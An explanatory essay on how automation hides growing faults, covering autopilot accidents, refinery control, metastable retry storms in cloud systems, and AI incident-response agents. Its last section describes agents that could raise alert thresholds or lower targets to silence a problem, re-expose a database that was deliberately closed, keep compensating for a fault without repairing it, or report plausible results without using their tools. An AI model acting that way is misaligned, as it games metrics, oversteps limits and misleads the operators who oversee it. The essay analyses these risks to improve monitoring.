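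The aircraft rolled onto its back and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds, with its nose almost 70° below the horizon at one point. In cloud, both pilots became disoriented and believed their attitude indicators, the instruments that show an aircraft's tilt, had failed. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the cloud and he could see the horizon. Forces of up to five times gravity had torn off large parts of the tail, but the crew landed safely in San Francisco, and only two people were seriously injured.

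The autopilot ran out of reserve while the 747 still had a good deal left. A pilot could turn the wheel more than twice as far as the autopilot could, and the rudder trim alone could balance a failed outer engine, but the captain used no rudder before he lost control. The reserve of the aircraft as a whole would therefore have misled an evaluator, because the autopilot was doing the compensating and couldn't use that reserve.

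### What the autopilot hid from the crew

The psychologist Donald Norman made the accident well known among designers. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), he describes an outer engine slowly losing power while the autopilot compensates and the crew remains unaware of the problem. When the autopilot reaches its limit, the crew has too little time to find the cause before the aircraft rolls and dives.

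The flight recorder confirms the part of this account in which the autopilot compensated and reached a limit. But the crew knew about the engine. The flight engineer saw that it wasn't responding, tried the throttle by hand and told the captain that it had flamed out (stopped burning fuel). The captain ordered a restart, although the plane was at 41,000 feet, well above the 30,000-foot ceiling for restarting an engine. A magazine account that the ACM Committee on Computers and Public Policy circulated in 1986 also says that the engineer reported the failure, but it says the engine only stuck at low thrust and never flamed out. The NTSB's version, in which the engine stuck first and flamed out later, fits the recorded drop in engine pressure and the generator that went offline.

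Norman's point about time is also doubtful. The NTSB found that the crew had more than enough time, since they did not lose control until over three minutes after the engine trouble began. Even after the wheel reached its limit, 67 seconds passed before the captain disconnected the autopilot.

The autopilot hid the growing wheel input, and with it the approach of the limit. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked" the coming loss of control. If the captain had been flying by hand, he would have had to make the correction himself and probably would have felt it increase. But his hands were off the wheel, and he did not regularly check its position.

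Masking explains the first two and a half minutes better than the last minute. Until 10:13:43 the attitude indicator showed almost nothing wrong. Then the right wing began to drop, and the indicator correctly displayed the growing bank, next to the airspeed indicator that the captain was staring at. He didn't notice the bank until he disconnected the autopilot. Compensation was no longer keeping the reading normal once the wing began to drop, so masking can't explain why he missed it. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

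How much fatigue contributed is less certain. It was 2:14 in the morning in Taipei, four or five hours after the captain's usual bedtime, and he had slept for about two hours in a bunk during the flight. The NTSB decided that the evidence didn't support fatigue as a cause, because the captain was following the engine problem as it developed and the first officer, with less time off duty, performed well. Albright, a pilot who has written a commentary on the accident, isn't convinced. He finds it hard to believe that two experienced pilots would fail so completely, and points out that the captain had crossed eighteen time zones in six days.

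The number of time zones crossed is weaker evidence of fatigue than it sounds, because it includes short trips between Taiwan and Japan, which are one zone apart, and the captain reported sleeping at normal Taipei hours on the four nights up to 17 February. The time of night is stronger evidence. A captain who fixes on one instrument and neglects the one beside it may be distracted, tired or both, and you can't tell which from his behaviour alone. The cockpit voice recorder might have helped, but it kept only the last 30 minutes and had recorded over the accident by the time the aircraft landed.

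### A fuel leak, an iced wing and a stuck valve

A crew can also catch the problem in the first phase. Norman quotes a voluntary report to NASA's safety reporting system, dated February 1987, about a three-engine aircraft that had just levelled off at 35,000 feet. The second officer was feeding all the engines from the middle tank when he noticed the level in tank 3 dropping. The captain sent him to look out of a cabin window. While he was gone, the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot and check. Once the autopilot was off, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring from one wing, leaving the aircraft about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been quietly holding it level.

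In this case, the crew deliberately disconnected the autopilot while there was plenty of reserve, to find out what it had been compensating for. The test was useful because someone was ready for the result. On Flight 006, disconnecting the autopilot removed a correction that the captain didn't know about.

In the crash of Comair Flight 3272, the autopilot determined when the crew had to take over. In January 1997, the twin-engined Embraer 120 was descending towards Detroit on autopilot with a thin, rough layer of ice on its wings. The crew had slowed to the 150 knots that air traffic control had assigned. During a left turn, the aircraft began to bank further than it should have, and the autopilot turned the control wheel to the right to oppose it. When the bank reached 45°, the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The aircraft rolled past the vertical within seconds, and all 29 people on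 board died.

In its 1998 report on that accident, the NTSB concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the growing force needed on the wheel and could have sped up or taken other action in time. It recommended that crews disconnect the autopilot in icing conditions. The accident is close to Woods and Branlat's pattern, including the bumpy handover, which came just as the stall warning went off. But the autopilot was only part of the explanation. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the Federal Aviation Administration's inadequate standards for flight in ice, including its failure to require safe minimum speeds. At a higher speed, the same ice and autopilot might have caused no trouble.

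This can happen in more ways in a process plant, which has many more control loops. But the official record of the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 matches the pattern only in part. An electrical storm that morning upset a unit with several distillation columns in a row. Each column had a controller that held the level of liquid in its base by adjusting an outlet valve. As the flow fell, the controllers correctly closed their valves. When the flow came back, one valve stayed shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering that column and couldn't leave it normally. The column's relief system sent the excess to the flare, where a drum overfilled and its outlet pipe broke. Roughly five hours after the storm, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

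Britain's Health and Safety Executive investigated and found that the false valve indication was one of several causes. The control system hid the stuck valve, and relief equipment moved the stress from the column to the flare drum. But no controller was holding a reading normal by making larger and larger corrections. The operators knew for hours that the unit was in trouble, and the investigators criticised the attempt to keep it running. The reactor with the fouled cooling valve better illustrates how a control loop can hide a fault, though it is a calculated example, not an accident.

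The worn valve described earlier showed up only in the log of commands, but at Milford Haven an independent measurement of valve position would have exposed the fault. An evaluator measuring control effort therefore needs both the command and the measured position, and should compare them.

### Automation that compensates for other automation

On Flight 006, the automatic throttle, the altitude hold and the autopilot's roll control were all responding to one bad engine. Later aircraft have many more such systems. Woods summarises a 2025 study in which Rayo and colleagues re-examined eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. They used process tracing, which follows a case step by step, and focused on the automation instead of the crew. At each stage, they looked for mismatches between what the people were doing, what the machines were doing and the actual situation, then traced how each mismatch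 developed and whether anyone resolved it.

They also found that one automated system can hide another's misbehaviour or wrong settings, and that when one system compensates for another's misbehaviour, it can carry the aircraft into unusual states from which the crew finds it even harder to recover. In the second case, compensation can make the problem worse as well as hide it. In the heated room, compensation delays somebody noticing the open window, but the window is no harder to shut at the end of the day. An aircraft that has spent a minute losing speed while an autopilot holds it level is in a worse position than it was at the start.

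Rayo and colleagues also found that difficulty changing the automation's settings can lead to "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control". This agrees with Woods and Branlat's account, though researchers from the same school of thought were likely to look for it. Because all eighteen cases were abnormal operations, they can show that these things happen but not how often, and they include no flights on which one automatic system compensated for another without any problem following.

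### Missing feedback or too much automation?

Norman argued that aircraft automation works properly under normal conditions but gives people too little feedback about what it is doing, so they can't respond well when it reaches its limits. He disagreed with the many people who took accidents like Flight 006 as evidence that aircraft had too much automation.

He supports this with a thought experiment. A captain hands control to the autopilot on one flight and to the first officer, who flies by hand, on another. From the captain's point of view, both flights are automated. If an engine loses power or a tank leaks, the autopilot compensates silently, while the first officer would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and wonder aloud what was happening. Because the captain is kept informed only when the first officer is flying, Norman concludes that the lack of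 such remarks matters more than the automation itself.

He also uses a case in which the crew lost track of the situation without any automation, the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft on Cape Cod. The first officer pointed out that the approach was too low, but the captain didn't answer because he had become incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The captain was also president of the airline and hardly ever answered such calls, so his silence did not seem strange.

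That case supports Norman's argument because it shows that a person at the controls can leave a colleague just as uninformed as an autopilot can. But it also weakens the argument, because people don't always provide the conversation that the thought experiment takes for granted. United Airlines had studied this in a simulator by having captains pretend to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. The other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise the problem, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

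A more difficult objection is that the feedback was already there. Autopilots of that generation turned the same wheel that the pilots used, so anyone in the cockpit of Flight 006 could have seen its position. Norman accepts this. While he was writing, he took part in an informal rerun of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, and the second officer failed to notice the turned wheel even though he had read the report of the original incident.

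Norman answers that the wheel was a poor cue and that nothing drew attention to it. This is reasonable, but it changes the claim. If "feedback" means only the information that a crew notices, then every unnoticed problem is a lack of feedback by definition, and no accident could count against his claim. The claim is testable if it is about a particular signal, for example that the captain would have acted differently if somebody had mentioned the wheel. Flight 006 suggests he might have, because when the first officer told him that the airspeed was falling, he gave it nearly all his attention from then on. A similar remark about the wheel at 10:13:05, when it was at 87% of the autopilot's limit, would have come 105 seconds before he disconnected the autopilot.

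An alarm could have done the same. If it had been set to sound at three-quarters of the limit, about 17°, it would have gone off by 10:13:05 at the latest, before the bank was visible. But the designer of any instrument can make the same argument for an alarm. Norman himself gives the overuse of alarms as an example of how not to inform people, because each instrument has its own fixed threshold and many of the warnings are unreliable. At Milford Haven, the operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. Rayo and colleagues say alert overload can obscure the cues a crew needs, and they found that false alerts from systems meant to deal with failures can prompt the wrong action.

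Norman's remedy was a system that comments on its work as a colleague would, continually and without nagging. In 1989 he thought it was easy to write a program that watched for one known problem, such as a steadily turning wheel, but no one knew how to write one for problems the designer hadn't foreseen. He concluded that automation was stuck at an intermediate level, able to take over the work but not to report on it, and that designers should make it either simpler or more capable.

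But more capable automation isn't necessarily more informative. If the 747's autopilot had been able to use the rudder, it might well have kept the aircraft level after the engine failed. It would also have kept the wheel near the centre, removing the one cue in the cockpit that showed the roll problem growing. Greater capability enlarges the reserve, but the designer still has to decide separately how to display what is left.

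Later proposals focus on that display. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* argues that a cockpit should show the automation's current targets, its limitations in reaching them and whether it is approaching an operational boundary. Woods points to a 2021 flight-deck demonstration by Farjadian and colleagues based on "capacity for maneuver", the room a controller has left before it saturates. Both would give the pilot a version of the percentage in the table for Flight 006, but somebody would still have to look at it.

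Accident reports also give a one-sided view of automation, because an accident that an autopilot prevents is seldom recorded. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, criticize how cockpit automation communicates but acknowledge that it has benefited safety. Norman also accepts that accident rates had fallen as automation spread. According to Learmount, in *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis*, 2,230 people died in 41 fatal airline accidents in 1985, the year of Flight 006 and the worst on record, compared with 420 in 11 accidents in 2025. Starting from the worst year exaggerates the improvement, and better engines, weather radar and training all contributed, so the figures don't measure how much of it came from automation. Even so, they make it hard to argue that airlines should have gone back to flying by hand.

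The same 747 made two of the flights that such statistics count as uneventful. On 15 and 18 February 1985, its No. 4 engine lost thrust at 41,000 and 43,000 feet. Both times, the crew restarted it at 30,000 feet or below and continued the flight. Mechanics inspected the engine both times, replaced some parts after the second failure, and found that it ran normally on the ground.

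## When the compensating response becomes the overload

A boiler that has reached its limit can catch up when the weather gets warmer, because running it harder doesn't make the room colder. In many computing systems, however, responses to a fault add to the load, and those responses can keep the system overloaded after the original trigger has gone. This is called a *metastable failure*, a term from *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021). Engineers had long known examples as "retry storms" or "death spirals".

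A metastable failure can look like decompensation at first, because in both cases a normal reading suddenly collapses. But once the disturbance ends, an undamaged system that has decompensated returns to normal, while a system in a metastable failure stays down until somebody intervenes.

### Hidden capacity

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, describe three states. A *stable* system has a low enough load to recover from any temporary overload by itself. A *vulnerable* system handles its normal load equally well, but a temporary overload can tip it into the third state, the *metastable failure*. The *hidden capacity* is the load that divides stable from vulnerable:

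hidden capacity = normal capacity / greatest amplification,

where amplification is the factor by which the system's responses can multiply the load or shrink the capacity.

Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90% of requests, so the two together can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests go to the database, but the hidden capacity is still 300. The database then answers too late for the cache to refill.

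When engineers at Twitter ran a peak-load test on a busy day, an overload was sustained by garbage collection, the routine clearing of unused memory. A long queue filled the memory, so the program paused more often to clear it, which made the queue longer. The engineers cut the load three times, but the success rate stayed below target until they restarted the service.

### A retry storm step by step

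Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 750. Charapko (2024) uses these figures with a twofold amplification in *It is OK to be Metastable*. In the example here, each client waits two seconds for an answer and makes up to three attempts. The server takes requests in order of arrival and can't detect which clients have given up.

Then something, perhaps a backup running on the same machine, halves the server's capacity. Requests now arrive 250 a second faster than the server can finish them. If the trouble stops after six seconds, the queue holds 1,500 requests. At full speed the server can process those in 1.5 seconds, so clients still get their answers in time. The queue takes another six seconds to empty, as new ones keep arriving.

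If the trouble lasts eight seconds, some clients give up and try again before it ends. The queue holds 3,500 requests by then, a wait of 3.5 seconds even at full speed. Every answer now comes too late, so every request uses all three attempts, and demand is 3 × 750 = 2,250 a second. The queue keeps growing even though the server is back to its full capacity of 1,000 a second.

An operator who cuts fresh traffic to 500 requests a second will see no improvement, because total demand is still 1,500. The queue shrinks only when fresh traffic falls below 1,000/3, or about 333 requests a second. Once the queue has cleared, the service can handle 750 a second again.

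Before the eight-second slowdown, every dashboard looks healthy. Nearly all requests succeed, the server is 75% busy, the queue is short and there are hardly any retries. The problem is harder to detect than the fouled cooling valve because the control effort looks normal too. A service whose clients never retried would give the same readings, but it would recover within eight seconds after the slowdown ended.

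The two services differ in the demand that the server would face if every request failed. An evaluator can calculate this demand by multiplying the rate of fresh requests, counted separately from retries, by the number of attempts that the software allows. Here the result is 2,250 requests a second, compared with a measured capacity of 1,000. Attempts multiply when software has several layers. If three layers each make up to three attempts, one click can send the last server 27 requests, and the hidden capacity drops to 37 requests a second.

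Retries create the trap only if the server also spends time on answers that nobody is waiting for. If it instantly turned away any request it couldn't answer in time, it could give 1,000 useful answers a second, and since only 750 new requests arrive each second, the backlog would shrink.

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates such a case. The server could handle ten requests a second and normally received five, with a five-second timeout and up to six attempts per request. The load then rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes. The server recovered when its queue had room for 35 requests, but with room for 150 it was still stuck half an hour after the surge. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds to clear, which is within the timeout, while a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds. An evaluator should therefore also compare the wait in a full queue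 with the timeout, even if the server is running at only half capacity.

Some metrics stay good during the failure. *Metastability and Distributed Systems* (Brooker, 2021) describes a system in this state as "Up, but down", because it completes plenty of work, none of it useful. A health check that counts completed requests would miss this gray failure.

### How common are these failures?

Huang and colleagues searched over 600 public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, including four each at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Seven of the 18 outages with a known duration lasted 4 to 10 hours, the most common range, and the longest lasted more than three days. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable failures.

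Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration, triggered about 45% of them, and traffic surges triggered about 35%. Operators had to reduce the load directly to recover from more than half of the failures.

In one of the four AWS cases, in September 2015, storage servers couldn't get information they needed from an internal service within the time allowed, took themselves offline and kept retrying. Engineers had to pause requests to the service before they could add capacity. Fortune (2015) reported that the service had been running near full capacity and that AWS's monitoring had apparently missed this.

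The survey can't give a rate for all outages because companies publish reports mainly about severe incidents, and many reports lack the detail needed to identify a sustaining response. Huang and colleagues used their judgement and marked several cases as only plausible. One case doesn't meet their definition. A database cluster running at 10–30% of its capacity had a large trigger and many retries, but recovered by itself when the trigger ended, after about ten minutes. This case is better evidence for the value of staying below the hidden capacity.

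### Predicting the next one

Isaacs and colleagues argue that testing alone is a poor way to find vulnerable systems because there are too many combinations of settings and traffic to try. They start with a mathematical model that takes seconds to run, then check suspicious settings in a simulator and on a dummy service. They stress test the real system only for the most promising cases.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model that tracks the number of requests in the system and the number waiting for a retry, and calculates how the pair is most likely to change next. When both numbers are small they tend to shrink, but past a tipping point they tend to grow. In one example, a server could handle ten requests a second and received 9.5, with a nine-second timeout and three retries. The queue was still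 full 600 seconds after a 200-second surge. Reducing the traffic to eight requests a second let the server recover quickly.

The server recovered at eight requests a second, although the hidden-capacity formula gives only 2.5 with four attempts per request. Huang and colleagues prove that a system below its hidden capacity always recovers, but not that a system above it never does. The surge in this example left about 100 requests in the queue, a ten-second wait that was barely over the timeout. Many requests probably still succeeded, so retries stayed well below their maximum. In the earlier example every request failed, so recovery required the full cut to 333.

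### What counts as metastable?

Researchers agree that a retry storm is a metastable failure, but they disagree about why. Alvaro and colleagues define a metastable system as one that settles quickly into one of several groups of states, then takes far longer to move to another. By this definition, even a stuck service will eventually recover by chance. They criticise an earlier definition because it also covered queues that receive more work than they can ever handle.

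In *Modeling Metastability*, Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025) define a metastable state by comparing two copies of a system. One copy goes through a temporary trigger, and both then receive the same input forever. If some such input makes their outputs keep differing, the trigger has left the first copy in a metastable state. They prove that a metastable state requires a feedback loop, but that a loop is not enough, since an ordinary queue has a loop but no metastable state. Their definition doesn't require harm, so it includes a system that produces one extra unit of output after the trigger, a difference an evaluator might not care about.

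Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) define metastable faults by their causes in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*. Each component would settle down if left alone, but as it tries to settle it disturbs the next component, and the disturbances form a loop. Whether this fault becomes a failure depends on the order in which the system does its work. They object that "self-sustaining overload" describes only symptoms and misses some cases.

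The main example comes from a large gaming platform. A program managed a group of servers that checked in with it regularly. If a server missed a check-in, the program put it to sleep and woke a spare. Servers went to sleep immediately but took much longer to wake, so for a while fewer of them shared the load. The remaining servers became overloaded and missed check-ins, so the program put them to sleep too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the servers that first crashed had recovered.

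The example is consistent with the overload definition, because overload made the servers miss their check-ins. But queueing delays didn't contribute, so an alarm for long queues would probably have missed the problem. Looking for causes also helps evaluators find better remedies. In a retry storm, the server could answer first attempts before retries, so more of its answers reach clients who are still waiting. That could end the failure without turning any customers away.

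By November 2026, researchers were finding similar traps in the servers that run AI agents. An agent sends many requests in one session, and the server stores the results of processing earlier text so it can reuse them. A burst of sessions can push these results out of memory. The server then has to redo the work, so the sessions last longer and keep competing for memory. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) found that pausing sessions already under way restored the service far more reliably than turning away new work. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (2026) also treats the problem as metastability, while *Inside the Trap* (2026) relates it to thrashing, a much older problem in which programs compete for too little memory.

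### The Amazon outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage in the company's Northern Virginia region. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. At 11:48 PM on 19 October, its network address disappeared. A delayed copy of an automatic program had overwritten the current address plan with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old plan as out of date, which left the address record empty.

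Engineers had restored the record by 2:25 AM, but the outage lasted until 2:20 PM. More than 80% of the outage came after they had fixed the trigger.

| Pacific time | What delayed recovery | Self-sustaining? |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 PM–2:25 AM | The empty address record | No, this was the trigger |
| 2:25–5:28 AM | Lease renewals that timed out and rejoined the queue | Yes, until engineers intervened |
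| 5:28–10:36 AM | A backlog of network updates | Probably not |
| 5:30–9:36 AM | Health checks that removed working equipment | Partly |
| 10:36 AM–1:50 PM | Limits on requests, which engineers lifted gradually | No |

The lease renewals are the clearest metastable failure. AWS can start a new virtual server on a physical machine only if its management system holds a current lease on that machine. Renewing a lease requires DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired during the first part of the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the management system had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out, and the system queued them again. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 AM they limited incoming work and began restarting the management computers, which cleared the queues. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout,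 so counting them would not have revealed the problem.

The health checks are harder to classify. They tested new servers before network updates had reached those servers, so working equipment alternately failed and passed. The changing results overloaded the health-check system, which then took more capacity out of service. This was a feedback loop, but the delayed updates were still contributing to it when engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 AM, so the account doesn't show whether the loop would have continued without the delays.

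*When the Cure Is Worse than the Disease* (Porter and Charapko, 2025) describes recovery cascades, in which one component's recovery triggers recovery work in the next, and the amount of work can grow at each step. The AWS outage fits this description well, since DynamoDB's recovery set off the lease renewals, and the recovery of the leases set off the network backlog.

AWS identifies the programming error in the address system as the root cause. Bronson and colleagues, whom Brooker quotes, would instead call the feedback loop the root cause, because many different triggers can start it. This outage would not have happened without the error, but another long loss of DynamoDB could have left the management system in the same state. AWS's planned changes address both problems. It will fix the error, limit how much capacity health checks can remove, slow incoming network updates when the queue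 is long, and test how the management system recovers.

### Common small benefits and rare large losses

Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, write that retries, queues, health checks and similar mechanisms prevent or mitigate "the vast majority of failures in the public cloud". They give no figures, but the claim is plausible. Nobody writes an incident report about a successful retry, so the benefits don't show up in a survey of outages.

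Charapko argues that running in the vulnerable state is acceptable if operators manage the risk, because avoiding it is sometimes impossible and otherwise requires a lot of spare capacity. The service in the example, with three attempts per request, would need capacity for more than 2,250 requests a second to stay in the stable state at a load of 750.

Brooker is concerned that day-to-day error rates make extra retries look better than they are. In the table, each attempt on an ordinary day is assumed to have an independent 1% chance of failing.

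| Attempts allowed | Requests that fail on an ordinary day | Demand if everything fails | Hidden capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 750 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 2,250 | 333 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 3,750 | 200 |

A team that looks only at the second column would keep adding attempts. A fairer comparison covers a whole year, in which the service receives about 24 billion requests. Allowing three attempts rescues about 237 million of them. A six-hour metastable failure loses about 16 million, so retries save more requests than they lose unless they cause about 15 such outages a year. But if only 0.01% of attempts fail on an ordinary day, retries rescue about 2.4 million requests a year, and one outage every seven years cancels the benefit.

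Counting requests probably understates the harm an outage does. A user who hits an isolated error can usually retry, while a six-hour outage affects every customer at once, along with any services that depend on the system. It is also hard to estimate how often outages will happen, because a vulnerable service may have run for years without a large enough trigger.

Operators often don't have to choose between the two. Suppose they cap retries at 10% of fresh traffic. Demand then can't exceed 825 requests a second, and the hidden capacity rises from 333 to 909. On an ordinary day, retries add only about 1% to the traffic, so the cap almost never applies and the service keeps nearly all the benefit of retries.

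*RetryGuard* (2025) proposes a more flexible version that detects a lasting mismatch between services and suppresses retries only when they become counterproductive. Brooker is wary of policies that change during an overload, because they give a system a second mode of behaviour that is hard to reason about. A fixed cap is simpler, and an evaluator can check it by briefly pushing the service past its limit and seeing whether it recovers.

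## AI agents as the compensating part of an infrastructure

Retry rules, autopilots and valve controllers respond to faults in ways a designer chose in advance. An AI agent has more freedom. It is a program in which a language model chooses an action, carries it out through a software tool, and reads the result before choosing the next. Cloud companies now sell agents that respond to incidents in running services, so an agent can be the part that compensates for a fault.

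### What agents do today

In 2026, Microsoft made its Azure SRE Agent generally available for site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping online services running. The company has deployed more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services and credits them with mitigating over 35,000 incidents and saving over 20,000 engineering hours a month. According to Microsoft's documentation, customers can have the agent automate any operation they could perform through Azure's command-line tool. Microsoft's news listing *azure sre agent* adds that the agent now has its own account identity and works with other teams' agents.

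AWS sells a competing product, DevOps Agent. InfoQ (2026) reports that it is also generally available and can investigate applications on Azure and on customers' own machines. According to AWS, the agent looks for an incident's root cause and writes a plan with steps to resolve the incident, confirm the result and undo the change if necessary. Another agent can then write any new code.

These are vendors' accounts of their own products, and "mitigating" could mean either repairing a fault or working around it.

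Published work on agents in chemical plants is still at the prototype stage. *OperAItor* tests agents on a simulated plant, and Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) provide two more simulators in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*. They note that earlier studies typically cover one task at one plant and leave most questions about deployment open. In their design, the language model proposes a change, such as a new set point, and a separate validator must accept it before the ordinary controllers carry it out.

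### One incident, step by step

Microsoft has published a demonstration in which its agent handles two staged incidents, with a person approving the actions. One began when a virtual machine's processor was too busy. The table shows how the cause of that incident could remain after each step.

| Step | In the demonstration | How the cause could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Processor use stays above 85% for five minutes | A fault that holds it at 80% never reaches the agent |
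| Diagnosis | The agent finds runaway PowerShell processes | The finding explains the load but not what started the processes |
| Action | The agent kills the processes | A scheduled job could start them again |
| Check | The obvious test is whether processor use has fallen | It falls even if the processes will be back tomorrow |

In the other incident, a website's health check failed because its database no longer accepted connections from the public internet. The agent switched public access back on and added a firewall rule. This was a repair if the setting was a mistake. But if a security team had closed the database on purpose, the agent would have restored the website by exposing the data, and the health check would still have passed.

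Suppose that a program leaks a quarter of a gigabyte of memory an hour, and an alert sounds when it has leaked four gigabytes. An agent restarts the program every 16 hours, which returns its memory use to normal. Then a new release doubles the leak. The agent now restarts the program every eight hours, and memory use still never goes above the alert level. At that rate, the agent mitigates 1,095 incidents a year, whereas an agent that repaired the leak would have mitigated one. An agent that compensates therefore scores higher on a count of mitigated incidents than one that repairs.

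### How an agent differs from a fixed controller

| | Fixed controller | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Adjusts one device, such as a valve | Does whatever its tools and permissions allow |
| Target | Holds the target that somebody has set | May be able to change the target |
| Effort | One variable, usually with a known limit | Steps, tokens and side changes, with no obvious limit |
| Record | A log of numbers | A log plus the agent's own written account |
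| Alert | Cannot alter it | May be able to alter it |

An agent can choose from more actions than a fixed controller, so it can remove evidence that the controller would have left. In the reactor with the fouled cooling valve, an agent that cut production by 30% in month 6 would bring the valve back from 57% to 40% open without cleaning anything. The lower production rate would then be the sign of trouble, but an evaluator might attribute it to weak demand.

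An agent's effort is also harder to define. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), which tested models that are now old, counted the extra tool calls that agents made after a fault. A simple agent made 1.2 extra calls per fault and recovered from 81% of faults, while an agent that stopped to reflect on its failures made 1.8 and recovered from 67%, so more effort did not mean more compensation.

The number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, is no better a measure. In *OperAItor*, one model used about 0.9 million tokens over 20 fault scenarios when nothing checked its proposals, and 8.0 million with the most elaborate checks. The plant stopped in seven scenarios in both cases. The ninefold increase came from the checking procedure, so a rise in tokens is evidence about a fault only if the rest of the set-up has stayed the same.

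Side changes, such as a new firewall rule or a lower production rate, have no common unit at all.

The agent's written account is a new and often useful kind of evidence, but a fluent account doesn't prove that the agent did the work. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 27 of 450 runs with faulty tools, an agent gave a plausible answer with little sign of having used its tools properly. In 17 of those runs, the agent made no tool call. The same problem occurred in 21 of the 450 matching runs without faults, so the faults were not the main reason.

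### Altering the alert is a different act

An agent could also respond to the busy processor by raising the alert threshold from 85% to 95%. This isn't compensation, because it stops the alert but leaves the processor as busy as before. The raw processor figures will show this problem at once, but they look normal when an agent has compensated for a fault, so the two cases need different checks.

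There are good reasons to change a threshold, such as an alert that keeps firing when nothing is wrong. But an agent that is allowed to change what counts as a problem, as well as fix problems, needs closer supervision than one that is only allowed to fix them. Microsoft lists Azure Monitor, which handles alerts, among the services for its agent, and the alert rule in the demonstration is ordinary configuration. An agent with broad permissions could presumably edit that rule, though nothing in the demonstration suggests that this happened.

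*OperAItor* lets its agents acknowledge an alarm, but not change the limits at which the simulated plant shuts down or override the protective system. That system reads the plant's true state, so a faulty sensor can't affect it.

Changing a set point falls somewhere between compensation and altering an alert. In one scenario, a drum that collects liquid from the distillation column began to leak, and an agent without a validator lowered the drum's target level. The controller then drew off more liquid to reach the new target, and the plant stopped after about 23 minutes instead of 46. Lowering the target would also have briefly narrowed the gap between the falling level and its set point, making a chart of that gap look better. If an agent can change targets, the evaluator should compare readings with the original targets.

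### Faults in tools and messages

Several groups in 2026 deliberately broke the tools or messages that agents rely on. Iannillo and colleagues used a program between the agents and their tools to corrupt, delay or drop replies. They based the mix of faults on 57,240 discussion threads about public tools. About 71% of the faults were explicit error messages, 19% were wrong or malformed replies without an error message, and 10% were delays or silence. The 1,350 runs covered 25 tasks, two models and three agent frameworks, with and without faults.

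Faults only slightly reduced the share of runs that finished, meaning they ended without crashing, timing out or using up their allowed steps. Depending on the model and framework, 95–100% of runs finished when there were no faults and 88–97% when there were. But the average task-completion score, which another language model awarded, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A dashboard of finished runs would have shown a small dip even though most of the useful work was lost.

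This is weaker evidence of masking than it may seem. More than 90% of the faults in the mix were permanent, and some of the tasks were probably impossible without the broken tool. On those tasks, an agent that reported the broken tool would also have finished with a low score. The scores show that "finished" is a poor indicator of success, but they don't measure how often agents claimed success they had not achieved.

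*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how often failures are silent. The study disrupted messages between cooperating agents in more than 29,000 runs, applying 15,882 faults. About 80% of these faults ended in a failed task. Among the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The share was 76.2% when part of a message went missing, because the rest was still readable and the next agent carried on with it.

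In 1,457 cases, about 9% of the applied faults, the fault disturbed the later work but the task still succeeded. These cases make up nearly half of all the runs that succeeded despite a fault. An evaluator who counted only completed tasks would have missed these disturbances, so this is a fairly direct measurement of masking, although it covers single tasks and not a service that runs for months.

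Repeated actions are a separate danger. If an agent updates a record and the confirmation gets lost, it can't tell whether the update happened, and trying again may apply it twice. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, replayed 96 recorded model responses through the software that executes an agent's actions, and made that software fail at chosen points. In 200 trials that combined a crash with a repeated request, each of three simple versions of the software carried out the action twice 117 times. A full version, which kept a lasting record of every action and worked with a receiving system that recognised repeats, never did.

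Xu then removed the record but kept the receiving system's protection against repeats. There were still no duplicates, but the agent's log had no final entry for any of the 170 actions that took effect in the relevant trials. This is an almost automatic result of removing the record, but it matters to evaluators because many of the changes they want to find could be missing from the agent's log for the same reason. The full version also ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest version, which gives operators a reason not to use it. Because the model responses were fixed in advance, the experiment tests the software around an agent, not the agent's judgement.

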